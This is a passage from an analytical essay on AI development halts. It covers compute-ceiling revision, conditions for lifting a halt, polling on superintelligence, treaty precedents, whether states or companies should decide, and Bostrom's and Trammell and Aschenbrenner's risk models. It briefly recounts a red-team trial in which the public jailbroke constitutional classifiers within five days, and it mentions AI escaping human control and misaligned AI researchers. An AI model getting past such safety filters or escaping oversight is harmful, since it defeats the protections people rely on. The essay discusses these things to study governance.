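Al Ramiah and colleagues want broader capability tests for revising the compute ceiling, but leave open which tests to use. They also want a substantial safety margin because testing is still imprecise. An expert panel would meet regularly and could lower the ceiling when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Regulators would need the power to act quickly. The precedent is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

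This is sensible, but it gives the panel a lot of power. Suppose a new model matches last year's best with a third of the compute, and the panel cuts the ceiling from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a developer was about to start a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the panel has blocked its model without examining its plans or hearing its case.

If the panel leaves the ceiling unchanged, it is also making a decision, because developers may then build more capable models every year. The halt would weaken in the same way under the MIRI draft, in which a deadlock between the United States and China leaves the ceiling unchanged.

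A legislature could avoid this by writing an annual cut into the law, but it would have to pick a rate. If it cut the ceiling threefold each year and progress was tenfold, the permitted capability would keep rising. If it cut tenfold and progress was threefold, the law would soon forbid models that nobody had thought dangerous. Experts can narrow the range of plausible rates, but choosing which mistake to risk means deciding how much benefit to give up for how much safety, and knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to decide that for everybody else.

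## When could a halt end, and who would say so?

A halt can continue through many changes to its compute ceiling, but ending it requires somebody to conclude that the reason for it no longer applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls in a single sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until there is at least "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not mention an agency, a compute ceiling or a government that would impose the prohibition.

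*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and five Nobel laureates. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count on the statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

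Supporters of the prohibition don't all seem to want the same thing. Stuart Russell described it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, an honest consensus on safety can never form and the prohibition is permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", an objection that safety research could not resolve.

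### Which scientists, and which public?

The statement's consensus condition doesn't specify a group or a percentage, so a government that wanted to apply it would first have to choose whom to ask. AI researchers know the technology best, but many of them work for companies that would profit if the halt ended. Safety researchers have thought hardest about the danger, though many chose the field because they were already worried. Economists and political scientists know more than either group about what superintelligence might do to jobs and governments.

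The question put to experts also matters. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone could report the same result as a 62% majority who put the chance below 10%, but a person who puts the chance of extinction at 8% has not called the technology safe. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to reduce them, and expects that today their answers would contradict each other and show no clear majority.

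The words "will be done" add another difficulty. Scientists can judge whether a method of controlling a superintelligence works, but computer scientists have no special authority on whether the company that builds one will use the method when rivals are close behind, because that depends on management and law enforcement.

Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a series of opinion polls or votes in elected legislatures. The statement does not specify which, or in which country. A superintelligence built in California could affect everyone in Nigeria, but Nigerians could not vote in an American referendum. Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain.

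The prohibition would not end automatically even if both conditions were met. The wording rules out lifting it earlier but does not specify who would lift it, so a legislature could keep the ban despite a firm consensus and a large public majority.

The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it would be unfair to judge the statement as a draft law. Fewer people would have signed a more detailed text. The buy-in condition also adds to the earlier proposals. The six-month letter would have let developers resume with experts' approval. Under the statement, scientists could not end the prohibition on their own, however sure they were, because people may not want a technology even if it is safe.

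### What Americans told the pollster

The institute released a poll with the statement. The pollster's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette Insights, 2025), describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted to match the national population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said many researchers believe such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts.

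| View on superhuman AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous, as the pollster classed it | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The split between 30% and 34% comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute donates to the site's publisher. The 11% was calculated by subtraction, because the pollster combined the bottom two groups as the 16% who were "bought in".

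The headline figure of 64% adds the top two rows, so it combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who would not accept it under any. The other headline finding, in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But "normal business processes" also fairly describes the status quo, and including the 11% who chose that answer raises the figure to 16%. Max Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" counts that 11% as opponents, along with everyone who was unsure.

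These corrections leave a large majority against building superhuman AI on present terms. The more interesting question is how much buy-in a safety breakthrough would produce. Suppose scientists confirmed that superhuman AI could be controlled, everyone believed them, and nobody's underlying view changed:

- 34% + 16% = 50% support, from those who were waiting for confirmation and those already in favor
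- 50% + 16% = 66%, if every ambiguous respondent joined them

Few people would call 50% strong buy-in. Some would call 66% strong, but that figure assumes everyone trusts the scientists, and one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Opinions could change a great deal during a long halt, but on these numbers the prohibition could easily stay in place even if the scientists were satisfied.

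Poll results also depend on the wording, so a government that wanted to announce buy-in could probably find a question that produced it. In a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%. An option labelled "regulation like software" ranked third overall, ahead of the pause. Respondents could support all of these at once, and many must have. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was their most popular choice.

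The answer could also depend on which members of the public are consulted. Bryson Gillette Insights tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those who got at least 12 of the 16 answers right, 72% were in the group opposed to developing superhuman AI on present terms, compared with 49% of those who got 7 or fewer. A citizens' assembly that spent a month learning about AI might therefore be harder to win over than a random sample.

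When asked who should determine whether and how to develop such AI, respondents ranked international scientific organizations first, national regulators a close second, and technology companies fourth. This ranking fits the consensus condition reasonably well, although people who want a scientific body to decide might not accept whatever it decides.

### How safe is safe enough?

The proposals that require evidence of safety set very different standards of proof.

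| Proposal | What someone must show | Evidence that might do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month letter | Safety beyond a reasonable doubt | Tests, plus an explanation of how the model works that leaves informed sceptics without a serious objection |
| PauseAI | That safety "can be guaranteed" | A mathematical proof |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus | Repeated surveys, or a formal assessment by scientific bodies |
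| Scher and colleagues | Years of solved alignment problems, consensus on the methods, and other conditions | Predictions about new models that later tests confirm |
| Scholefield and colleagues | That the risks are not unacceptable | Audits of models, security and management |

Only a proof could be a strict guarantee. Finke describes a 2023 plan by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for producing one. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned, write down a safety requirement, and have a computer check a proof that the algorithms meet it. The proof would cover only that requirement. An engineer could perhaps prove that a system never sends data outside a building, but nobody knows how to write "will not disempower humanity" as a requirement a computer can check. Many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach, and PauseAI accepts that its ban might last forever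 if those developers are right.

Testing is more practical, but it can mislead. Finke recounts a trial of constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Well-paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking the system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions, although they succeeded on many individual ones. The developer then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If a halt had been set to end when the system passed the private test, it would have ended before the public challenge exposed the system's weakness.

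A third approach is to try to explain a model's outputs completely by listing the concepts, or "features," that its computation uses. Before ending a halt, a regulator could require a capable model whose behavior such a list fully explains. Most researchers who study how models work internally take this approach, but they haven't agreed on a definition of success that a treaty could use.

Scher and colleagues suggest a wider set of conditions for ending a halt: a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Governments might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and stability between states. Scher and colleagues present all of this as open to debate,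 and Article XV of their draft agreement gives it unlimited duration.

A track record may be weaker evidence here than in most fields, because the next case may not resemble the earlier ones. During the halt, researchers would build their record on models below the ceiling, while Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where people could not recover from a failure. Ten years of success with weak models would show that the researchers are competent, but it would be much weaker evidence that their methods work on something far smarter than they are. That is probably why the draft also asks for consensus on the methods, but the experts who form the consensus would have the same limited evidence.

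Some people think a short halt would be enough, because AI systems could carry out the alignment research themselves. OpenAI had a team working toward this but disbanded it, and Anthropic still pursues it. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems capable of the work might be too weak to solve the problem quickly or might be misaligned, and that building stronger ones would add to the danger. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They would still prepare for a much longer one, since nobody knows how hard the problem is and governments can end a long halt early.

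Ordinary safety regulation does not require proof that nothing will go wrong. Under British workplace law, for example, employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", so they may stop when the burden of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Regulators also license nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines that they know will occasionally kill people.

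The same approach to a halt would compare the danger that another period of delay removes with the benefits it gives up. Suppose ten more years of research would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. With about 8 billion people alive and about 60 million deaths a year:

- 0.5% × 8 billion = 40 million expected deaths avoided
- 10 × 60 million = 600 million deaths from all causes during the delay
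- 40 million ÷ 600 million = about 7%

If the forbidden AI would have prevented more than 7% of those 600 million deaths, say by curing diseases, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Below that threshold, the halt should continue. The calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, and including them could justify a far longer halt. It also relies on invented probabilities, whereas an aviation regulator has decades of crash data.

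If ending the halt required a guarantee of safety, or proof of it beyond a reasonable doubt, even a 0.5% chance of extinction would keep the halt going. Scholefield and colleagues' standard of "unacceptable" risk is closest to ordinary regulation, since it lets somebody decide that a known risk is worth taking. Scher and colleagues also want world leaders to weigh risks against benefits when they choose how long to pause. They argue that societies accept strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against dangers hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly than a 10% chance of extinction. That is a strong argument for starting a halt if the 10% estimate is roughly right. The argument weakens as research lowers the estimate, and at some point the same comparison would favor resuming development.

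### Finke's seven ways to end a halt

Finke's study of the conditions for lifting a halt, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the most careful work on the question. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a ceiling on training compute, while a few weaker AI powers have not joined. The signatories cannot switch off each other's data centers, so each keeps to the agreement mainly to protect its reputation.

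A good condition for lifting a halt should be accurate, preserve sovereignty, be verifiable and have precedent in earlier treaties that worked. Finke ranks the four qualities in that order. The condition has to remain accurate even when people try to defeat it. Companies would work to satisfy its letter whether or not the danger had passed, and opponents of AI might work to keep the halt after the danger had passed. Preserving sovereignty means leaving each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, and it ranks high because a government with no way out is more likely to cheat.

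These are the grades for the seven types of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lifting condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
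| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

An agreement with no lifting condition can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can terminate a treaty at any time if they all consent. A government may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, but only within narrow limits. Finke thinks the likeliest such change is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to overtake the members. (The body of the study grades precedent for this option as low, while its table has medium.)

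A fixed time limit is easy to check and familiar to diplomats. It is a poor way to judge when a halt should end because the date isn't tied to the level of danger, and because developers who expected the halt to expire would spend its last year preparing to race.

Individual withdrawal protects sovereignty best, but it lets one government decide for itself what counts as extraordinary. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States still treats it as bound. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that a signatory could leave in time to keep its lead if an outsider began building one. The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give twelve months' notice and surrender its chips.

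The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke admits that a lack of accidents among restricted models does little to show that unrestricted ones would be safe, and that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A treaty that required zero incidents would probably never allow the halt to end, so negotiators would need to choose an acceptable rate.

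A single global project would reduce the pressure to race, since its members could slow down without losing to a rival. Its existence would not show that superintelligence was safe. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only type with high accuracy. It covers safety research as well as society's readiness for cyberattacks, unemployment and other upheavals. The simplest version is a council of experts who decide when enough progress has been made. The council might estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and recommend ending it once the two numbers were close. (In the study as printed, the agreement would end when it was lowering the risk substantially, which must be a slip.) Governments might still reject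 the council's answer because they cared more about unemployment than extinction, or were more or less cautious than its members. Finke therefore suggests asking narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of technical problems. That is easier to judge, but somebody has to be sure the list is complete.

Public consent is not among Finke's seven criteria, and the four qualities help to explain why. Consent is not evidence that the danger has fallen, so it would do badly on accuracy, and governments might see a foreign public's veto as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Yet people can reasonably refuse a technology that experts consider safe, and the criteria don't account for that.

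### What older treaties do instead

Finke surveyed nine treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defenses, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them states when its purpose has been fulfilled and the whole treaty should end. Their provisions on ending deal mainly with a country that wants to leave early.

The treaties follow a similar pattern but differ in detail, and two of the figures in Finke's study need correcting. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, was to run until at least the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended for every party at the end of 1936, after less than 15 years rather than the 24 that Finke gives. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six.

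The absence of lifting conditions is not as discouraging as it sounds, because most of these treaties forbid things that the parties never expect to want again, such as biological weapons, or want to limit indefinitely, such as the spread of nuclear arms. A halt on AI is different if its supporters hope to build the technology eventually. Negotiators would have no model for writing lifting conditions, but they would not be repeating a failed approach.

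The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a useful precedent for a vote on whether a halt should continue. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would choose between extending it for fixed periods and extending it forever. They made it permanent in 1995. Under a majority rule, no single country can end the treaty or keep it in force. However, the nuclear powers accepted this rule in a treaty that let them keep their own weapons.

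The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer influenced Finke more than any other precedent. In 1985 its parties did not know enough to set binding limits, so they agreed to do research first. Two years later they negotiated the limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose limits at once and decide later how to lift them.

The recommended agreement ends after five years. During that time, a new organization proposes conditions for lifting the halt, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The parties need to accept these conditions before they apply. If the parties still disagree after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Any party can leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events occur.

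Giving governments the final word guards against an organization that is too lax or too strict. On the most natural reading, it also means that an unresolved disagreement ends the halt. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. The halt could then end just when experts were most divided, which is odd for a design that ranks accuracy first. The best defense is that governments might never sign an agreement that could trap them. Finke mentions a variation in which a chosen group of signatories can approve the conditions without the rest, which would help if the obstructive government was outside the group.

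### Sixty percent of the specialists

Suppose every proposal took effect worldwide on the same day, and five years have passed. In surveys, 60% of AI specialists and 55% of the public call further development safe. The United States wants to resume training, but China does not.

| Proposal | Does the halt end? | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month letter | Probably, in practice | Each developer decides whether the protocols are good enough |
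| Yudkowsky's moratorium | No | It is indefinite and has no voting rule |
| PauseAI | No | Nobody has guaranteed safety |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | 60% is not a broad consensus, and 55% is not strong buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues | No | China has a veto |
| Miotti's compute cap | Unclear | The treaty leaves the voting rule to later talks |
| Scholefield and colleagues | There may be no halt | Development continues unless the institutes find the risks unacceptable |
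| Finke | Yes, unless the parties have already agreed on conditions | The United States can refuse an extension |

Under the six-month letter, 40% of specialists still have doubts, and it would be hard to call them all unreasonable. But nobody enforces the letter's standard, so a developer could resume once its auditors were satisfied.

PauseAI's agency would reach the same answer as the statement, but for a different reason. Even agreement among 95% of specialists would not be a guarantee if the other 5% had found a real flaw. China's objection alone would matter little, because the veto that PauseAI added in 2026 covers only deployment and requires a coalition.

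Under the MIRI draft, China's objection is enough to keep the halt in place. If France had objected instead, the United States and China could have lifted the halt anyway. Under Finke's agreement, China's objection would not extend the halt, because continuing it requires agreement. If the two governments had accepted a test in the third year, such as approval by two-thirds of an expert council, 60% approval from the specialists would fall short and the halt would continue.

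Suppose the research goes very well, and 95% of specialists and 80% of the public are satisfied, but China still refuses. On any ordinary reading, this meets both of the statement's conditions. The MIRI halt would still continue unchanged, and an American government that disagreed could leave only by giving up its chips.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose China changes its mind, but only 20% of specialists think development is safe and 10% of the public wants it. Under both the statement and PauseAI's proposal, the halt would continue. The Executive Council of the MIRI agreement could lift it immediately, because Scher and colleagues offer their record of solved alignment problems as a suggestion and leave the decision to the Council. Article XIV allows revisions that are necessary to achieve the agreement's purposes, and the two governments making the revision would also judge whether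 it was necessary.

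## Why should states decide, and not the companies?

Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments could end the halt against the advice of most scientists and the wishes of most of the public. A government with that power is not obviously better placed to decide than a company's board. The four arguments for preferring governments concern consent, competition, conflicts of interest and irreversible mistakes.

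### The risk falls on people who never agreed to it

1. Training a more capable model could kill or seriously harm people everywhere.
2. Nobody may expose people to a serious risk without their consent, or the consent of someone entitled to give it for them.
3. A developer's management is not entitled to consent for the public. An elected government is, for its own citizens.
4. So a government should decide whether the developer may train the model.

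Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, but pedestrians have some say through their votes, because legislatures set the speed limits and decide who may drive. Driving is therefore less of an exception to the rule about consent than it seems. The public has no comparable say over frontier training.

One objection to letting states decide is that most voters know little about machine learning, and politicians may be worse at judging a model than the engineers who build it. A legislature could forbid a harmless model out of fear or approve a dangerous one because it was impressed. Governments are also slow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, described their response to that summer's incidents as mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

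This objection confuses two questions. How likely a model is to cause a disaster is a technical question, and developers often have the best information about it. Whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking for the sake of better medicines is a value judgment, and an engineer's answer counts for no more than a nurse's. Governments already separate these questions for dams, where engineers estimate the chance of failure and public authorities decide how much risk to accept. This arrangement works only if officials can check what developers tell them, because a regulator that gets all its facts from the developer will tend to reach the developer's conclusion.

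The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a harder problem for the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that people have different interests in when superintelligence arrives. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from the risk of building it soon than someone young and comfortable, and often has less time to wait for it to become safer. A ten-year delay would also affect people who have not consented to it, such as a 75-year-old with cancer.

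The consent argument therefore supports letting both the patient and a healthy 25-year-old vote on whether development continues, but it does not favor a halt over development. A government can offer them that vote, and a company does not. Applied strictly, the argument also makes a national government's decision insufficient, because Congress cannot consent to a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria.

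### No developer can stop alone

1. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rivals do.
2. So no developer will stop by itself, even if all of them would prefer a general stop.
3. Only an authority with power over all of them can make stopping the better choice for each.
4. So such an authority should decide.

In a simple invented example, two equally strong companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. A disaster would cost each company 100, whichever one caused it.

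- If both pause, they split the market and there is no risk: 50 each.
- If one races, it wins 90 of the market and creates a 20% chance of disaster. It gets 90 − 20 = 70, and the other gets 10 − 20 = −10.
- If both race, they split the market but the chance of disaster is 30%: 50 − 30 = 20 each.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| A races | 70, −10 | 20, 20 |

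Whatever B does, A gains by racing. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B pauses, and 20 instead of −10 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 20 each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A government with power over both companies can change their payoffs. If it fines a company 40 for racing, racing alone brings 30 and racing together brings −20, so pausing is better whatever the other company does. But the government also has to catch violators. If it catches only half of them, the expected fine is 20, and a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing then brings 0 on average and pausing brings −10.

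The dilemma also depends on how much the companies mind a disaster. Suppose each counted it as a loss of 500, which is reasonable for people who expect to die in it. If its rival raced, a company would then get −100 by racing too and −90 by pausing, so each would pause on its own. The argument therefore applies to developers who think the danger is small or who ignore most of the harm to other people.

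Developers can pause on their own for a while. According to Parekh, by late September OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so the argument for states deciding still holds for any longer pause.

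### Governments race too

If A is the United States and B is China, the same table describes two countries that each want the strongest AI. Handing the decision to governments would then only replace a race between companies with a race between countries. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued more generally that fear of being conquered can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it becomes.

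In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how a pact between two such countries might hold. Many of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. In Gan's analysis, one country is six months ahead of the other. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so if the leader halts, the follower also slows and needs 12 months to catch up.

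If both countries pause, each gains from the lower risk, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can deter this if the other side would have time to respond. But the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, with total compute doubling every six months in Gan's scenario. A secret project by the follower would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pact.

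| Scenario | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| Basic version | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never do |

None of these would last the five years that the AI Futures Project proposes for a pause. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months. Gan finds that even when a pact would benefit both countries, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so neither can gain by stopping first.

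Gan assumed the national payoffs and the monitoring costs, so the exact figures in months mean little. Gan's more believable result is that a pause becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate. Negotiators could slow this by limiting chip production as well as chip use.

Moving the decision to governments improves the odds of ending the race, though it doesn't end it. There are only two leading powers, and unlike companies, they can inspect each other's data centers and threaten sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms while they were enemies.

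### The builder profits from a yes

1. People who gain from one answer to a question should not have the final say on it.
2. A developer gains if the answer is that it may train its model, while other people bear most of the cost of a mistake.
3. So someone other than the developer should decide.

This doesn't require anyone at the company to be dishonest. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 billion and bring customers another $50 billion in benefits, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The developer is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that.

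- For the developer: $20 billion − 1% × $500 billion = a gain of $15 billion
- For everyone together: $70 billion − 1% × $10 trillion = a loss of $30 billion

The developer would train the model even though it knew the exact odds. Making the developer liable for the damage would not help much, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the remaining $9.5 trillion.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks profit influences what AI companies build and how they lobby. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that he said the leading developers other than Google assign few people to health care because their revenue comes from coding. He also said that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until a few hours before he said this, so he has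 some inside knowledge, but these are still only his accusations.

Commercial interest does not determine everything a developer does. In September the CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Governments also have conflicts of interest. A defense ministry may want a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and a finance ministry may want the tax revenue. Unlike a company, a government that decides badly also has an army. Bostrom warns that exempting national security from a pause would push AI out of civilian companies and into the military. That could mean more destructive uses, less transparency, less competent safety work and a higher risk of a coup.

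A government has less reason than a company to ignore the harm from a disaster, because its own citizens would suffer, although it may well ignore harm abroad. A democracy can also separate the ministry that wants a model from the regulator that judges it, and let courts and legislators oversee both. These checks work poorly in a dictatorship, and in any country when the project is secret. If several rival governments share the decision, each has a reason to scrutinize the others' military projects, though they may also refuse harmless ones out of spite.

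### A mistaken yes cannot be undone

1. If an authority wrongly forbids a model, it can change its mind later, and the world loses only time.
2. If it wrongly allows a model that escapes human control, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.
3. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, whoever wants to risk the worse one should have to show that it will not happen.
4. So the burden of proof falls on the builder.

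The burden-of-proof argument covers who must prove safety but not who should judge the proof. It supports state authority only when combined with the companies' conflict of interest, because the burden means little if companies judge their own evidence.

Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence would do harm, because people would go on dying in the meantime. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

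His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it today gives people a longer expected life than never launching it whenever:

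(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

The limit depends mostly on the assumption about aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Developers could delay a launch rather than choose between launching now and never, because safety research could reduce the danger in the meantime. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during that year, which counts against waiting only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the loss is 2.5% × 80% = 2 percentage points. The gain and loss are about equal, so the wait is hardly worth it.

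Bostrom's exact rule is to launch when the danger has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how quickly research reduces the danger. (For a yearly fall of *g*, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).) The rule gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger at which to launch | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
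| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In this model, slow research is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, expect a better quality of life after superintelligence, or dislike gambling with their lives. These differences change the best delay, but it is usually still less than a decade unless the initial danger is very high.

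Most people would probably be horrified at the idea of launching an AI with a 19% chance of causing extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances, although Häggström, at 58, has less time to wait than most people. They disagree partly about future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work.

Economists who weigh extinction against faster growth can also reach much stricter conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the acceptable level of extinction risk depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is above one, a planner who wants the best for society accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI would make the economy grow. With a risk aversion of two, for example, each doubling of consumption adds half as much satisfaction as the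 one before, so even endless growth adds only a limited amount. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, but applies it to years of healthy life instead of consumption. A person could therefore consistently refuse to risk extinction for higher consumption but accept some risk for another thousand years of life.

Bostrom leaves room for governments to pause AI development. He thinks a short pause would do the most good late in development, once a system is capable enough to be superintelligent but before anyone deploys it fully, because researchers could then study the system itself. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to the opposite of a ban on training, since someone would have to build the dangerous system before the pause.

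### Does slowing down make the world safer?

The argument from irreversibility assumes that a halt reduces total danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that slowing technology in general often increases it.

The argument is simplest when the danger comes from technologies that already exist. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until better defenses arrive in 20 years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 10 years and the chance would fall to about 10%. If technology stopped, the danger would never end, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Growth also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

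But the supporters of a halt mainly fear the step to a more capable model. When developing a technology is itself dangerous, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. In their model the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each step, so without any policy response it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1):

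- if ζ = 0.5, the total risk falls by about 30%
- if ζ = 1, it stays the same
- if ζ = 2, it doubles

The middle case is a problem for anyone who wants a temporary pause. If each new model carries its own risk of disaster, building models more slowly does not help unless people use the extra time to reduce that risk. Stopping altogether is the safest option in this case.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. They say this result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and they assume for much of their analysis that governments respond well to danger. The result also concerns speeding up every technology at once. In one of their examples, speeding up a dangerous technology while safety measures improve at their old pace makes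 catastrophe certain. A halt on frontier training that lets safety research continue is a targeted measure, which they would accept if it slowed other technological progress only a little. That condition may not hold for AI, because AI's supporters expect it to drive progress in everything else.

The answer then depends on how much a year of research improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) imagines a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, since a foreign rival would catch up in about a year. The scenario starts with an AI that can automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Getting from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

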